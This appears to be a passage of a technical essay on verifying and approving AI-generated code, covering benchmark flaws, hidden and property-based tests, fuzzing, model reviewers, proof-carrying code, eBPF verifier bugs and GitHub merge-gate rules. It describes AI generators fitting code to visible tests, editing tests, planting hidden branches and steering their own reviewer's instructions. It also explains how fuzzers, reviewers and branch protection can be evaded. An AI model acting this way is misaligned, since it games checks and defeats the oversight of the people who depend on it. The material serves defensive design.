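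OpenAI then recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports two reviews of the 731 public tasks. An automated review with a final human judgment found 27.4% of them broken, and a separate review by engineers found 34.1%. Some tests again rejected correct code. Others checked too little, so incomplete fixes could pass, and the engineers named this weak checking as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. OpenAI has an interest in faulting tests that its models fail, but it published specific examples from the first audit that anyone can check. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs SWE-bench Verified independently, also labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

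Both benchmarks adapted their tests from real software projects, where developers had written them to check one particular change. A company that reuses its old tests to judge generated code is doing much the same thing and should expect them to reject some correct code.

Human review reveals false admissions among code that passed its checks. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without being told who had written them. The maintainers accepted only 68% of a sample of human patches that the projects had already merged, so METR adjusted the results for this strictness. After the adjustment, about half of the AI patches that passed the tests would still not have been merged.

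Not all of these were false admissions for a gate's purposes, because the maintainers rejected some patches for poor style. But they rejected others for failing to solve the problem or for breaking other code. The agents had only one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better. Compilers appear to be harder. *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026) reports that, even for the best agent, an expert judged more than 60% of the LLVM patches that passed the tests to be invalid.

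OpenAI and METR studied different aspects of false rejections. OpenAI asked whether a problem's tests could reject a correct solution, and looked only at problems that a strong model often failed. METR asked whether particular patches that had failed the tests were correct, and its maintainers found valid ones for only 1 of 27 issues. Both results can be right despite seeming to conflict, because a patch can be wrong even when its tests are unfair. An operator should measure both, because OpenAI's question reveals faulty tests and METR's shows how much good code the gate is losing.

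### Why some tests should be withheld

Passing a test is good evidence only if bad code would probably have failed it. Suppose half of all candidates are good, and a good one passes the tests 95% of the time. If a bad candidate passes 10% of the time, then about 90% of those that pass are good. If the generator can read the tests and write code to fit them, bad candidates might pass 60% of the time, and only about 61% of those that pass would be good. If it can also edit the tests, bad candidates might pass as often as good ones, and half of those that pass would be good, the same share as before testing.

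Even without any intent to cheat, a generator that repairs its code until the visible tests pass may fix only the cases those tests cover. Deliberate gaming makes the problem worse. When the generator writes its own tests, one misreading can also shape both the code and the tests, as Chen and Cheng acknowledged.

Even when the test files are hidden, a model may have learned what it needs to pass them from public sources. OpenAI's February audit found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible from the description alone. One set of tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the release notes of Django, the web framework the problem came from. Those notes are public and were probably in its training data. Tests that a company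 writes from its own records, such as past frauds, are less exposed to this problem.

Withholding tests can also cause false rejections. A developer who could read the tests would have known to name the function `get_annotation`. The fair arrangement is to publish every name, format and rule that the tests rely on, and to withhold the inputs and expected answers. The generator still needs some visible tests, and the operator can compare the pass rates on the visible and withheld tests. A candidate that passes every visible test but fails many withheld ones has probably been fitted to the visible ones.

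### Property-based tests and the 5,000 cases

*Property-based testing* checks a general rule on many generated inputs. To test that a larger amount never lowers the fraud score, the tool creates pairs of requests that differ only in the amount, runs the candidate on both and compares the scores. Nobody has to know the right score. The generator can safely read the rule, as long as the tool draws fresh inputs for every run. Most of the effort goes into writing the rule and the code that produces sensible inputs, since running a small service thousands of times usually takes little computing time.

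The 5,000 cases in He and Yu's record can be turned into a statement about how often the candidate might fail. Let *q* be the share of inputs on which it breaks a rule. The chance that *n* independent cases all pass is

(1 − *q*)^*n*.

Setting this to 5% and solving for *q* gives approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 5,000 cases with no failures, the failure rate is therefore at most 3/5,000, or 0.06%, with 95% confidence. This means that if the true rate were higher, a run with no failures would have had less than a 5% chance of happening.

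That is reassuring, but a service that handles a million transactions a day could still fail on 600 of them. The record also doesn't show how the tool divided the cases among the four behavioural rules. If each rule got 1,250 cases, each rule's limit would be 0.24%.

The calculation holds only for inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. For example, the faulty scorer treats payments above $10,000 as safer. If the tool draws amounts evenly between $0 and $100,000, about 18% of pairs will have one amount on each side of that threshold, and 5,000 pairs will almost certainly expose the fault. If the tool stops at $5,000, no number of pairs will expose it. The record would then show 5,000 cases and no counterexamples, just as it would for a correct scorer, so it should also state how the tool chose its inputs.

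The hidden branch that marks one account as clean is much harder to hit. Suppose account numbers are 64-bit values. If all 2^64 values are equally likely, the chance that 5,000 random cases include that account is

5,000 / 2^64 ≈ 2.7 × 10^−16.

Trying half of the possible values at a million tests a second would take about 290,000 years. The 0.06% limit is still correct, since the branch affects a far smaller share of inputs. But the limit applies to randomly drawn transactions, and the person who planted the branch can choose which account to use. Random testing is therefore suited to finding honest mistakes but nearly useless for finding planted behaviour.

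An operator can do better by testing every account the company has. If there are ten million accounts and each test takes a millisecond, this takes under three hours. The tool also needs a rule that the branch would break, such as the clause suggested earlier that two accounts with identical data must get the same score. Even then, an attacker could evade the test by opening the account afterwards, or by making the branch respond only to a particular combination of account and amount. Covering every possible input would take a formal proof.

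### Fuzzing

A *fuzzer* also generates inputs automatically, but modern fuzzers use the results of earlier runs to guide this. Kokkonis and colleagues describe how AFL++, one of the most widely used, makes small random changes to existing inputs and records which parts of the program each new input reaches. It keeps inputs that reach neglected parts and changes them further. Fuzzers normally look for crashes, so a pass means that the program did not crash while being fuzzed for a given number of hours from a given set of starting inputs.

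The absence of a crash is weak evidence that code works. *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* (2025) examined patches that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote for crashes in the kernel, the core of an operating system. Of 31 patches checked by hand, 14 stopped the crash but bore little or no resemblance to the developers' fix, and the checkers classed them as wrong. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) describes one way this happens, in which an agent prevents the crash by setting a variable to a valid value but also hides the error that the program should have reported.

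However, fuzzing can be far better at finding planted triggers than the calculation above suggests. AFL++ can split a comparison with a fixed eight-byte value into eight comparisons of one byte each. Each correct byte then lets the program reach new code, so the fuzzer keeps the input that contains it. In principle, this reduces the search from 2^64 possibilities to about 8 × 256, or 2,048.

A working backdoor doesn't crash the program, so a test can trigger it without detecting it. Kokkonis and colleagues' tool, ROSA, compares the requests that a program makes to the operating system when it handles similar inputs. If one wrong password produces an error message and another starts a new process, something is probably hidden in the password check. ROSA found each of the 17 backdoors in at least some of its eight-hour runs, taking an hour and a half on average when it succeeded. A person had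 to inspect about seven suspicious inputs per program, at roughly two minutes each.

Of 180 runs, 24 failed, all because the fuzzer never generated the trigger. An attacker can make the trigger harder to find by having the code compare a hash of the input with a stored value, because getting one byte of the input right then brings the fuzzer no closer to a match. For the fraud scorer, a static rule could refuse any code that hashes an account number, since the service has no obvious need to do so.

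Another reason ROSA would probably miss the fraud scorer's hidden branch is that the branch could make the same requests to the operating system as any other transaction and only return a lower number. A team would do better to combine the fuzzer's search with the rule about accounts with identical data, so that the wrong score counts as the failure.

### Review by another model

The last check in many pipelines is a second language model that reads the change and comments on it. These reviews are cheap. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) measured costs between about $0.003 and $0.01 per review for two Claude models. A model can also flag things that no rule covers, such as a scorer that treats a single account differently.

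An approval is weak evidence that code is free of defects, however, because these reviewers miss most defects. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), the strongest systems detected about a third of the known defects in real changes, and Google's commercial Gemini Code Assist detected 8.1%. If 30% of candidates are defective and a reviewer catches a third of those with no false alarms, 22% of the candidates it approves are still defective.

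Real reviewers raise many false alarms too. Kumar and colleagues ran two models on an outside benchmark of 50 real changes in which people had identified 136 issues. Claude Haiku 4.5 found 41% of the issues, and about a third of its comments matched one. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 22%, and a slightly larger share of its comments matched. The true share of valid comments may be higher, because the benchmark can count a valid comment as wrong if no human made it. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) acknowledges that its own scoring gives no credit for such comments.

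Kumar and colleagues tested five models on their own samples. The models found about 70% of security flaws, between 13% and 25% of logic errors, and almost no performance problems. The best model's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, fell from 0.847 on small artificial bugs to 0.066 on real changes. That fall probably exaggerates the difference, because the researchers' automatic labelling treated every line changed by a fix as a bug, and real fixes often include unrelated tidying. One of the three researchers also works for VibeOps, which sells code review.

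Another approach is to combine several reviews, which raised F1 by up to 43.67% on 1,000 real changes in *SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025). Kumar and colleagues report the opposite for pairs of models, but their figures show fewer bugs in two pooled sets of findings than in one of them alone. Pooling can't reduce the number of bugs found, so this result shouldn't count for much.

SWE-bench scores do not establish that agents can replace human reviewers. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that they already can, partly because the best agents solved more than 70% of the benchmark's problems by late 2025. But SWE-bench measures how often an agent's patch passes the tests, not whether the agent can find faults in someone else's code. Maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the patches that passed.

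Model reviewers sometimes reject good code for reasons that another tool could have disproved. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a model rejected 219 of 504 patches that had passed their tests. It cited compilation errors for five of them, although they must have compiled for the tests to run. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) describes a model guessing what a library function did from its name when it couldn't see the source. A pipeline should give the reviewer earlier check results and require that the reviewer support an objection with a failing input where possible.

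*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) proposes an automatic version of this. When a reviewer rejects a program and suggests a fix, a filter runs the original and the fixed version on the same tests. If both pass and behave identically, the filter treats the fix as unnecessary and accepts the original. This should reduce false rejections of non-malicious code, but it would be dangerous with a hostile generator. If the reviewer noticed the hidden branch in the fraud scorer and proposed deleting it, the two versions would behave identically unless a test used that one account, and the filter would overturn a correct rejection. An objection to code that the tests never ran should go to a person instead.

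## Proving safety properties before code runs

A proof can cover inputs that no test will ever try. Even if every test misses the fraud scorer's hidden branch, nobody can construct a valid proof that the scorer gives the same score to any two accounts with identical data. Finding a proof can take a long search, but checking one is mechanical because each step must match a rule on a fixed list. A gate can therefore leave the search to an untrusted generator and only check the proof.

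### Proof-carrying code

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, applied this idea to an operating system kernel that had to run small programs from untrusted applications. They called the method *proof-carrying code*, and Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), set out more of its theory. It has five steps:

1. The host publishes a safety policy. This contains rules for what each machine instruction may do, the axioms a proof may use, and a precondition, which lists the facts the host guarantees when it calls the code.
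2. The producer uses the policy to compute a *verification condition* from the code. This is a logical formula that, if true, guarantees that the code obeys the policy.
3. The producer proves the formula and sends the machine code together with the proof.
4. The host computes the verification condition again from the code it received.
5. The host checks the proof against its own formula. If the proof is valid, the host runs the code without further safety checks.

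The fourth step removes the need to trust the producer. If someone alters the code in transit, the formula usually changes and the old proof no longer matches it. If the altered program still passes, it also obeys the policy. Necula and Lee point out that a signature does not give this assurance.

### A proof that a loop stays inside its array

Suppose part of the fraud scorer adds up *n* numbers from an array called `feature`:

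```
i = 0
total = 0
while i < n:
    total = total + feature[i]
    i = i + 1
```

The policy allows the code to read `feature[i]` only when 0 ≤ *i* < *n*, and the precondition guarantees that *n* ≥ 0 and that the array has *n* entries. Because the loop can run any number of times, the producer must also supply a *loop invariant*, a statement that holds whenever the program reaches the loop's test. Here the invariant is 0 ≤ *i* ≤ *n*, and the verification condition requires three things:

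- **At the start:** if *n* ≥ 0, then 0 ≤ 0 ≤ *n*.
- **At each read:** if 0 ≤ *i* ≤ *n* and *i* < *n*, then 0 ≤ *i* < *n*.
- **After each round:** if 0 ≤ *i* ≤ *n* and *i* < *n*, then 0 ≤ *i* + 1 ≤ *n*.

All three follow from simple arithmetic on whole numbers. The invariant holds at the start and still holds after every round, so every read is within bounds, whatever the value of *n*.

If the generator had written `i <= n` in the loop's test, the loop would read one entry too many. The condition for reads would have to hold when *i* = *n*, where it is false, and no other invariant would change that. A dishonest producer could not pass the check by supplying a false invariant, because the host checks that the invariant holds at the start and after each round.

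The rules must also match the machine's arithmetic. A 64-bit register wraps around to zero after its largest value, so *i* + 1 can be smaller than *i*. That can't happen in this loop, because *i* is always less than *n* when the program adds 1.

Necula and Lee tested the method on four packet filters, small programs that decide which network packets an application receives. The filters had between 8 and 47 instructions, and checking each proof took between 0.8 and 2.4 milliseconds. The filters then ran about ten times as fast as versions in the standard interpreted language, whose interpreter checked every memory access. For one filter, the time saved matched the time spent checking the proof after the filter had processed 1,200 packets, or a little over a second of traffic on their network.

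None of those filters contained a loop. For a 39-instruction checksum routine with a loop, Necula and Lee had to write the invariant by hand. Necula thought proving finished programs this way was unlikely to scale to realistic sizes, and hoped compilers would produce the proofs instead.

The trusted computing base includes the proof checker, the program that computes the verification condition, and the policy itself. The checker took about five pages of C, which is close to what Anderson asked for. The axioms need more care, because one false axiom can make an unsafe program provable. Necula admits that he chose the axioms for arithmetic "a bit haphazardly", adding more as he needed them. The agent that invented axioms while verifying a cryptographic library shows why the system generating the code must not be able to add axioms. *Prototyping Proof Carrying Code* (Wildmoser, Nipkow and colleagues,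 2004) presents a framework that reduces another part of the trusted base, because its verification-condition generator has a machine-checked proof of soundness.

### Java and WebAssembly

Most production systems restrict the language enough for a fixed algorithm to establish a few properties of every program it accepts, rather than requiring a full proof from the code's producer.

A Java virtual machine runs *bytecode*, the instructions that a Java compiler emits. Before running bytecode from an untrusted source, the virtual machine checks the type of every value the code handles and refuses code that would, for example, use an integer as a reference to an object. Modern compilers record the expected types at the points where branches meet, so the virtual machine can check them in one pass instead of inferring them. As with loop invariants, the producer supplies these records and the host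 checks them. But as Necula and Lee note, bytecode types can't express whether an index is within an array's bounds, so the virtual machine checks each array access at run time.

WebAssembly is a portable instruction format that browsers and servers can run. Its validator also makes a single pass, checking the types of values and confirming that each branch leads to an enclosing block. The program's ordinary data sit in one continuous memory, and the run-time system keeps every access inside it. This protects the host but not the program's own data. A C program compiled to WebAssembly can still write past the end of one array into another, so a faulty scorer could corrupt its own results.

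Both validators would admit the scorer with the hidden branch. Comparing an account number with a constant is well typed and stays inside memory.

### The eBPF verifier

Linux can load small eBPF programs into its kernel to filter packets or trace events. The eBPF format descends from the interpreted filters that Necula and Lee used for comparison. A stray write inside the kernel could give an attacker control of the whole machine, so the kernel analyses each program before loading it.

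The verifier simulates the program one instruction at a time. It records whether each register holds a number or a pointer. For a number, it also records the smallest and largest possible values and which bits are known. A byte read from a packet could be anything from 0 to 255, so the verifier does not let the program use it as an index into a 16-byte array. If the program first tests whether the byte is less than 16, the verifier follows both outcomes and allows the access only on the path where the range has narrowed to 0–15.

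Following both outcomes of every test soon takes a lot of computation. Twenty independent tests in a row produce 2^20 paths, or just over a million. The verifier therefore drops a path when it reaches a point it has already analysed and an earlier safe state covers every value the registers could now have. It also limits its total work. Since Linux 5.2, the limit for privileged programs has been a million simulated instructions. A safe program can't load if its analysis exceeds the limit.

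The verifier also rejects some short, safe programs, because it largely tracks each register separately. Suppose *i* is between 0 and 15 and the program sets *j* = 15 − *i*. The sum *i* + *j* is always 15, but the verifier records only that each number is between 0 and 15, so it gives the sum a range of 0 to 30 and rejects it as an index into a 16-byte array. The programmer can add a redundant bounds check on the sum to get the program accepted, but an optimising compiler may delete the check because it always succeeds.

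Besides rejecting safe programs, the verifier has admitted dangerous ones. At the Pwn2Own contest in March 2020, Manfred Paul used a flaw, CVE-2020-8835, to take control of a Linux machine. After certain comparisons, the verifier worked out the lower 32 bits of a register by truncating the register's smallest and largest possible values to 32 bits. For a range of 1 to 2^32 + 1, both ends become 1, so the verifier recorded that the lower half was always 1, even though the register could hold 2. A few instructions could then turn this mistake into a number that the verifier recorded as 0 but that was 1. Multiplying that number by any distance and adding the result to a pointer gave access to memory far outside the array.

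A later flaw, CVE-2023-2163, was in the code that decides which paths the verifier can skip. The verifier treated some unsafe paths as covered by earlier safe ones and never analysed them. Google researchers found the flaw by fuzzing the verifier.

The verifier's main source file had passed 20,000 lines by 2024, and an error almost anywhere in its logic can admit a bad program. Proof-carrying code separates finding a proof from checking it, so a mistake in finding one should produce only an invalid proof. A sound checker would have rejected the step that Paul exploited, because no correct rule of arithmetic allows it. Linux developers have kept the large verifier, but since 2021 they have by default stopped ordinary users from loading eBPF programs, which limits who can exploit the next flaw.

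### Proofs written by language models

For most software, the main obstacle was that someone had to write the invariants and the rest of the proof, as Necula and Lee found with their checksum routine. Researchers now test whether language models can write these proofs in three main languages. In Dafny and in Verus, which works on Rust programs, the author adds conditions and hints to the code, and an automated solver fills in the remaining steps. In Lean, the author builds a full proof using *tactics*, commands that construct parts of it, and a small kernel checks the result.

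The benchmarks set very different tasks. In DafnyBench, a model must restore hints that were removed from working programs. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reports 725 successes out of 782 on this benchmark. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) puts the best single model at about 89% and warns that the benchmark tests only local repairs. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), models must produce verified code. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) turns programming-contest problems into separate tests of specifications, code and proofs, and *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) attempts the proofs in Lean. Smaller sets include *VERINA* (2025), with 189 Lean problems, and *AlgoVeri* (2026), with 77 problems on classical algorithms for comparing all three languages.

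| Benchmark | Tasks | What the model receives | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | 782 | A program and its specification, without the proof hints | Dafny accepts the program and the specification is intact | 92.7% |
| *A benchmark for vericoding* | 12,504 in the full set | A formal specification | The verifier accepts the model's code and proof | 82.2% in Dafny, 44.2% in Verus, 26.8% in Lean |
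| VeriContest, proof only | 1,006 | A specification and correct code | Verus accepts the first attempt, with both unchanged | 13.82% |
| VeriContest, end to end | 1,006 | A plain-language description | Specification, code and proof all pass at the first attempt | 6.76% |
| VeriContest, proofs in Lean | 1,007 | A specification, code and description | Lean accepts every proof, within 40 official checks each | 100% |

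The rise from 13.82% to 100% comes from repeated attempts and verifier feedback as well as better models. In their main test, Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 one attempt per problem. On a sample of 200 problems, ten independent attempts solved 20.5%, while ten rounds of repair using the verifier's error messages solved 48.5%. Serbanuta and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and let it run Lean an unlimited number of times. It proved all 1,325 theorems derived from the problems, at a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 each.

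Serbanuta and colleagues make the verifier they tested, so they have an interest in a good result. But they also ran the original Verus task on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, allowing ten attempts at each. Opus 5.5 solved 49 of them, 18 on the first attempt. The reference Verus proofs had been public since May, so the model may have seen them. No Lean proofs of these theorems existed beforehand, though the public Verus proofs could have suggested useful invariants.

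Finding the proof no longer looks like the bottleneck for short programs that already have a specification. But the median VeriContest program has 33 lines, and the benchmark leaves out floating-point arithmetic and complex data structures.

A gate could copy Serbanuta and colleagues' acceptance rules. The theorem and the translated program must match the original files byte for byte, the proof may use only Lean's three standard axioms, and a clean copy of the project must pass the check again.

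### Weak and wrong specifications

A verifier can accept a program while proving very little about it. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier system in which a model writes Dafny code for translation into Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for one set of simple tasks, but 94.7% of those had no *postcondition*, the statement of what a result must satisfy. For these programs, Dafny had proved properties such as termination, but nothing general about their answers. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to the separate specification. Vempaty and colleagues blame the way people report the results, since the earlier system's prompt never asked for postconditions.

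Requiring a postcondition gives only limited assurance that a verified program is correct. In Vempaty and colleagues' system, every verified component must refer to its specification, yet 11.5% of fully verified programs on one Rust benchmark and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. Faults in translation or in the tests could explain some of these failures. But of the 1,316 verified programs that passed the tests, only 535 also passed the benchmark's checks of the specification.

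Models that see faulty code while writing a specification often copy its faults. In one group of programs, *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* reports 17 specifications by GPT-5.4-mini that let an error through because they followed the faulty code, and 12 that were merely too weak.

The best answer is to test the specification before using it to judge code. Xie and colleagues converted most of their postconditions into programs and ran them on outputs known to be wrong. This exposed 60 incomplete postconditions, about 6% of the benchmark, even though people had already reviewed them. In one problem, the code must return the first and last positions of a number in a list, using −1 if the number isn't there, but the postcondition accepted −9 and −8. The fraud team could run the same test with deliberately bad scorers, including the one that approves everything.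 The protocol needs another clause if any of these scorers satisfies all the existing ones.

A good specification is worth the effort. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek et al., 2026) provides formal specifications for the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. A quarter of Claude Opus 4.8's patches that passed the tests violated the specification on at least one input. Giving the model a correct formal specification raised the share of problems it solved from 85% to 95%. Because the specifications started from the known correct patches, some of the violations may reflect details of those patches that the original problem didn't require.

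### From the proved program to the running one

Most of these proofs are about source code or a translation of it, while the machine runs a compiler's output. Serbanuta and colleagues, for example, state their theorems about Lean translations of the Rust programs. They ran 105 of these translations on 19,555 test cases, and every output matched the Rust code's. These tests are good evidence that the translator is correct, but they don't prove it, and they don't check the compiler that builds the final binary.

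Necula and Lee avoided this problem by proving properties of the machine code itself, which removes the compiler from the trusted computing base. Another option is a verified compiler such as CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that the assembly code it produces behaves as the C source does. Most teams will have neither, so they should count the compiler as trusted and also test the compiled artifact. Even eBPF has this risk, because the kernel usually translates a program into machine code after verifying it. In 2021, developers fixed a bug in that translation (CVE-2021-29154) that miscalculated jump lengths, so a program that had passed the verifier could run arbitrary code in the kernel.

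The binary in production may also come from a different build. Proof-carrying code prevents this substitution because the host checks the same bytes it is about to run. A gate that checks a proof of the source at merge needs a digest to link the result to the image that the build system later produces.

A proof can also fail because its model of the machine leaves something out. Necula and Lee ignored the processor's cache and timing, which were irrelevant to the properties they wanted to prove. In 2018, the Spectre attacks showed that when processors run instructions ahead of time on guessed paths, they leave traces in the cache that can reveal secret data. One published attack used eBPF code that the verifier had accepted, and Linux developers later extended the verifier's analysis to these paths. A host can respond to such a flaw only by correcting its policy and rechecking the code it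 has already admitted.

### A new proof for every version

Hu and colleagues object that a proof applies to only one binary, so each regenerated version needs new evidence. This objection was stronger when experts wrote proofs by hand. At the median cost and time per proof in Serbanuta and colleagues' work, one agent could write 100 proofs, one for each new version, in under six hours for about $120. Proofs for larger programs would cost more, and nobody knows how quickly the cost grows.

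Hu and colleagues also point out that a hostile generator does not have to prove anything. If the gate fails closed, withholding a proof only keeps the generator's own code out of production. Their objection is stronger for device drivers, because no model of the hardware is complete.

Proof suits only some parts of the fraud scorer's protocol. He and Yu list formal specifications as one way to express behavioural invariants, but the team still has to measure latency and memory use. The scoring rules are better candidates for proof, especially if the service calculates in whole numbers, because many proof tools handle floating-point arithmetic poorly or not at all.

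The team can make the account clause almost trivial to prove by separating the code that fetches an account's data from the function that computes the score. If the scoring function receives the data and the transaction amount but not the account number, and the language prevents it from reading anything else, it can't treat two accounts with identical data differently. Proving that a larger amount never lowers the score would also rule out a secret amount that turns a high score into zero, unless every smaller amount with the same data also scored zero. An attacker could still plant a branch that responds to an unusual combination of account data, or hide one in the fetching code, which has to handle the account number but should be short enough for a person to read.

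## Approving code that no person wrote

The fetching code may be short enough to read, but the gate still needs evidence that someone other than its author read and approved it. Google requires approval from at least one engineer besides the author for most of its source code. This *two-person rule* is part of a system meant to stop any employee acting alone from reaching user data through code. According to a Google document last updated in May 2024, the protection applies whether the employee is malicious, has lost an account to an attacker, or has more access than intended.

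A second reader catches ordinary mistakes, as tests do, but requiring their approval also means an attacker has to deceive or control two people. An engineer who wanted the fraud scorer to ignore one account would need a colleague to approve the branch.

The rule assumes that a person wrote the code. If a developer asks an agent to rewrite the scorer and then approves the result, the record shows an author and a reviewer, but only one person took part.

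### Who counts as the author

On GitHub, a developer proposes a change by opening a *pull request*, a request to merge a set of commits into another branch. GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, can also open them. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, a developer who asks Copilot for a pull request can approve it, but that approval doesn't count toward the number the repository requires, so someone else must approve it too. GitHub therefore treats the person who wrote the prompt as an author. This is sensible because a person can add a hidden code path by prompting for it as easily as by typing it.

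It is less clear how to treat people who join in later. Since the change announced in GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025), Copilot has acted only on comments that mention it by name and come from someone with write access. A colleague who directs the agent this way has helped to write the code, but the rule as worded covers only the person who asked for the pull request. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises a study by Duma and colleagues, who found that people involved in AI-written pull requests were often steering the agent rather than reviewing its code independently. A careful team would discount the approval of anyone who had steered the agent.

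Teams that run their own agents have to build an equivalent rule. If the agent works under a shared service account, the developer who prompted it may look like an independent reviewer. If it works under the developer's account, one colleague's approval gives the right number of people, but the record doesn't show that a machine wrote the code. The gate should record both the agent's identity and the person who started the task.

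The *Source* requirements of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an open specification, define a "trusted person" as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. At Level 4, the highest, two trusted persons must agree to every change to a protected branch. They can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. An agent isn't a person, so when it uploads its own work, two trusted persons must review it. The requirement doesn't stop the person who wrote the prompt from being one of them, but that person has to review the code. Under GitHub's rule, they could merge it unread once a colleague had approved it.

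### When the reviewer is a model

GitHub announced on 1 September 2026 that a model's approval can count toward the required number of approvals for a pull request (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*). The feature is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can limit it to certain file paths, and a new commit cancels the approval. If a developer writes a change and Copilot approves it, the change can satisfy GitHub's rule with only one person involved, but it would not meet SLSA Level 4.

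A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended automatic reviews to pull requests opened by bots, including Copilot's own agent. GitHub doesn't state in its announcement of approvals, or in its guide to the feature, whether Copilot's approval counts on code that Copilot wrote. An operator should find out in a test repository before turning approvals on.

Whether a second model is a second party depends on whether one person, one stolen credential or one planted text could control both. Two agents under one account fail this test because whoever controls the account controls both. Separate accounts don't help if one administrator can rewrite the instructions for each. Using models from different vendors should reduce shared mistakes, but both may read the same bug report with the same malicious instruction in it. The chance that a bad change gets through is

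P(the author writes it) × P(the reviewer approves it, given that the author wrote it).

A model might approve 60% of bad changes overall but nearly all of those caused by an instruction it has also read, so using it as a second reviewer would catch almost none of them.

GitHub's reviewer takes its custom instructions from the branch under review, so that teams can try new instructions before merging them. This also lets an agent that can edit the instruction files tell its own reviewer what to overlook. *Choir* avoids this by taking its rules from the version before the change. On GitHub, a team can at least exclude the instruction files from the paths that Copilot may approve.

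### What a merge gate enforces

GitHub enforces approvals through *branch protection*, a set of rules that an administrator attaches to a branch. The rules can require approvals from a certain number of people, or from a *code owner*, someone responsible for particular files. They can also require *status checks*, the results that tests and scanners report to GitHub. The settings in GitHub's *About protected branches* leave several gaps for an agent with write access:

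- The agent can add a commit after people have approved the change. SLSA requires review of the final revision, but on GitHub an administrator has to turn on the setting that cancels earlier approvals when the change is altered. A weaker setting requires only that someone other than the last person to push approves the latest version.
- Any person or program with write access can report that a check has passed, unless the administrator specifies which app's results count.
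- GitHub accepts a required check with the status "skipped" or "neutral", so a check that never ran can satisfy the rule. This is the opposite of failing closed. A team can close the gap by adding a final job that always runs and fails unless every other check has succeeded.
- If a reviewer who asked for changes is unavailable, anyone with write access can dismiss the objection, unless the administrator has restricted who may do so.
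- Administrators are exempt from all these rules by default.

Two changes that each pass their checks can also fail when combined. For example, one change to the fraud scorer might start passing amounts in dollars while another adds a threshold in cents. A *merge queue* tests each change together with the latest main branch and the changes ahead of it in the queue. If a required check fails, GitHub removes the change from the queue. The tests run on a temporary branch, whose commit has a different hash from the one in the pull request, according to GitHub's *Managing a merge queue*. The human reviewers therefore approved a different commit from the one that passed the final checks, and nobody reviewed the combined code.

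### How much people still review

The most detailed evidence on reviewers' capacity comes from a single company. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized business-software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the figure for early 2025. Part of that rise was a company-wide trend. After removing it, He and colleagues estimate that AI use multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools.

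The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of human reviewers rose only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. If these shares and the volume start from the same period, the company had about nine times as many pull requests that no person had reviewed. The share on which a human reviewer commented also fell, from about 39% to 21%, and the median reviewer approved twice as many pull requests without comment.

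None of this produced a visible drop in quality. The share of changes that undid earlier ones stayed flat. He and colleagues also call the merge rate "essentially flat", though it fell from 91% to 85%. They warn that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The measures would also miss the fraud scorer's hidden branch, which would not be undone until someone found it.

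In the study by He and colleagues, the firm's AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same developer in the same month. They took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge, but went through no more rounds of review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites Zhong and colleagues, who found 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code across 278,790 review conversations. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author and adjusted for size, which may explain some of the difference.

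Studies of other projects also find little human review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged open-source pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Some of those projects may have had no one else available to review the code.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compared review rates across at least 54,000 merged pull requests per quarter. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI use. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors probably account for much of it. The rate for "fleet operators", a heavily automated group, fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line on all code, including code with no trace of AI.

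### Automated review at Salesforce

Salesforce has built a system, Golden Gate, that can block a merge based on a language model's findings. Cazalet, who runs software engineering at Salesforce's MuleSoft business, describes its use there in *How MuleSoft Is Raising the Trust Bar for AI-Generated Code*. Golden Gate consists of narrow checks called skills. One looks for changes that quietly weaken other checks, for example by switching off a security rule or letting the pipeline continue after a failed test.

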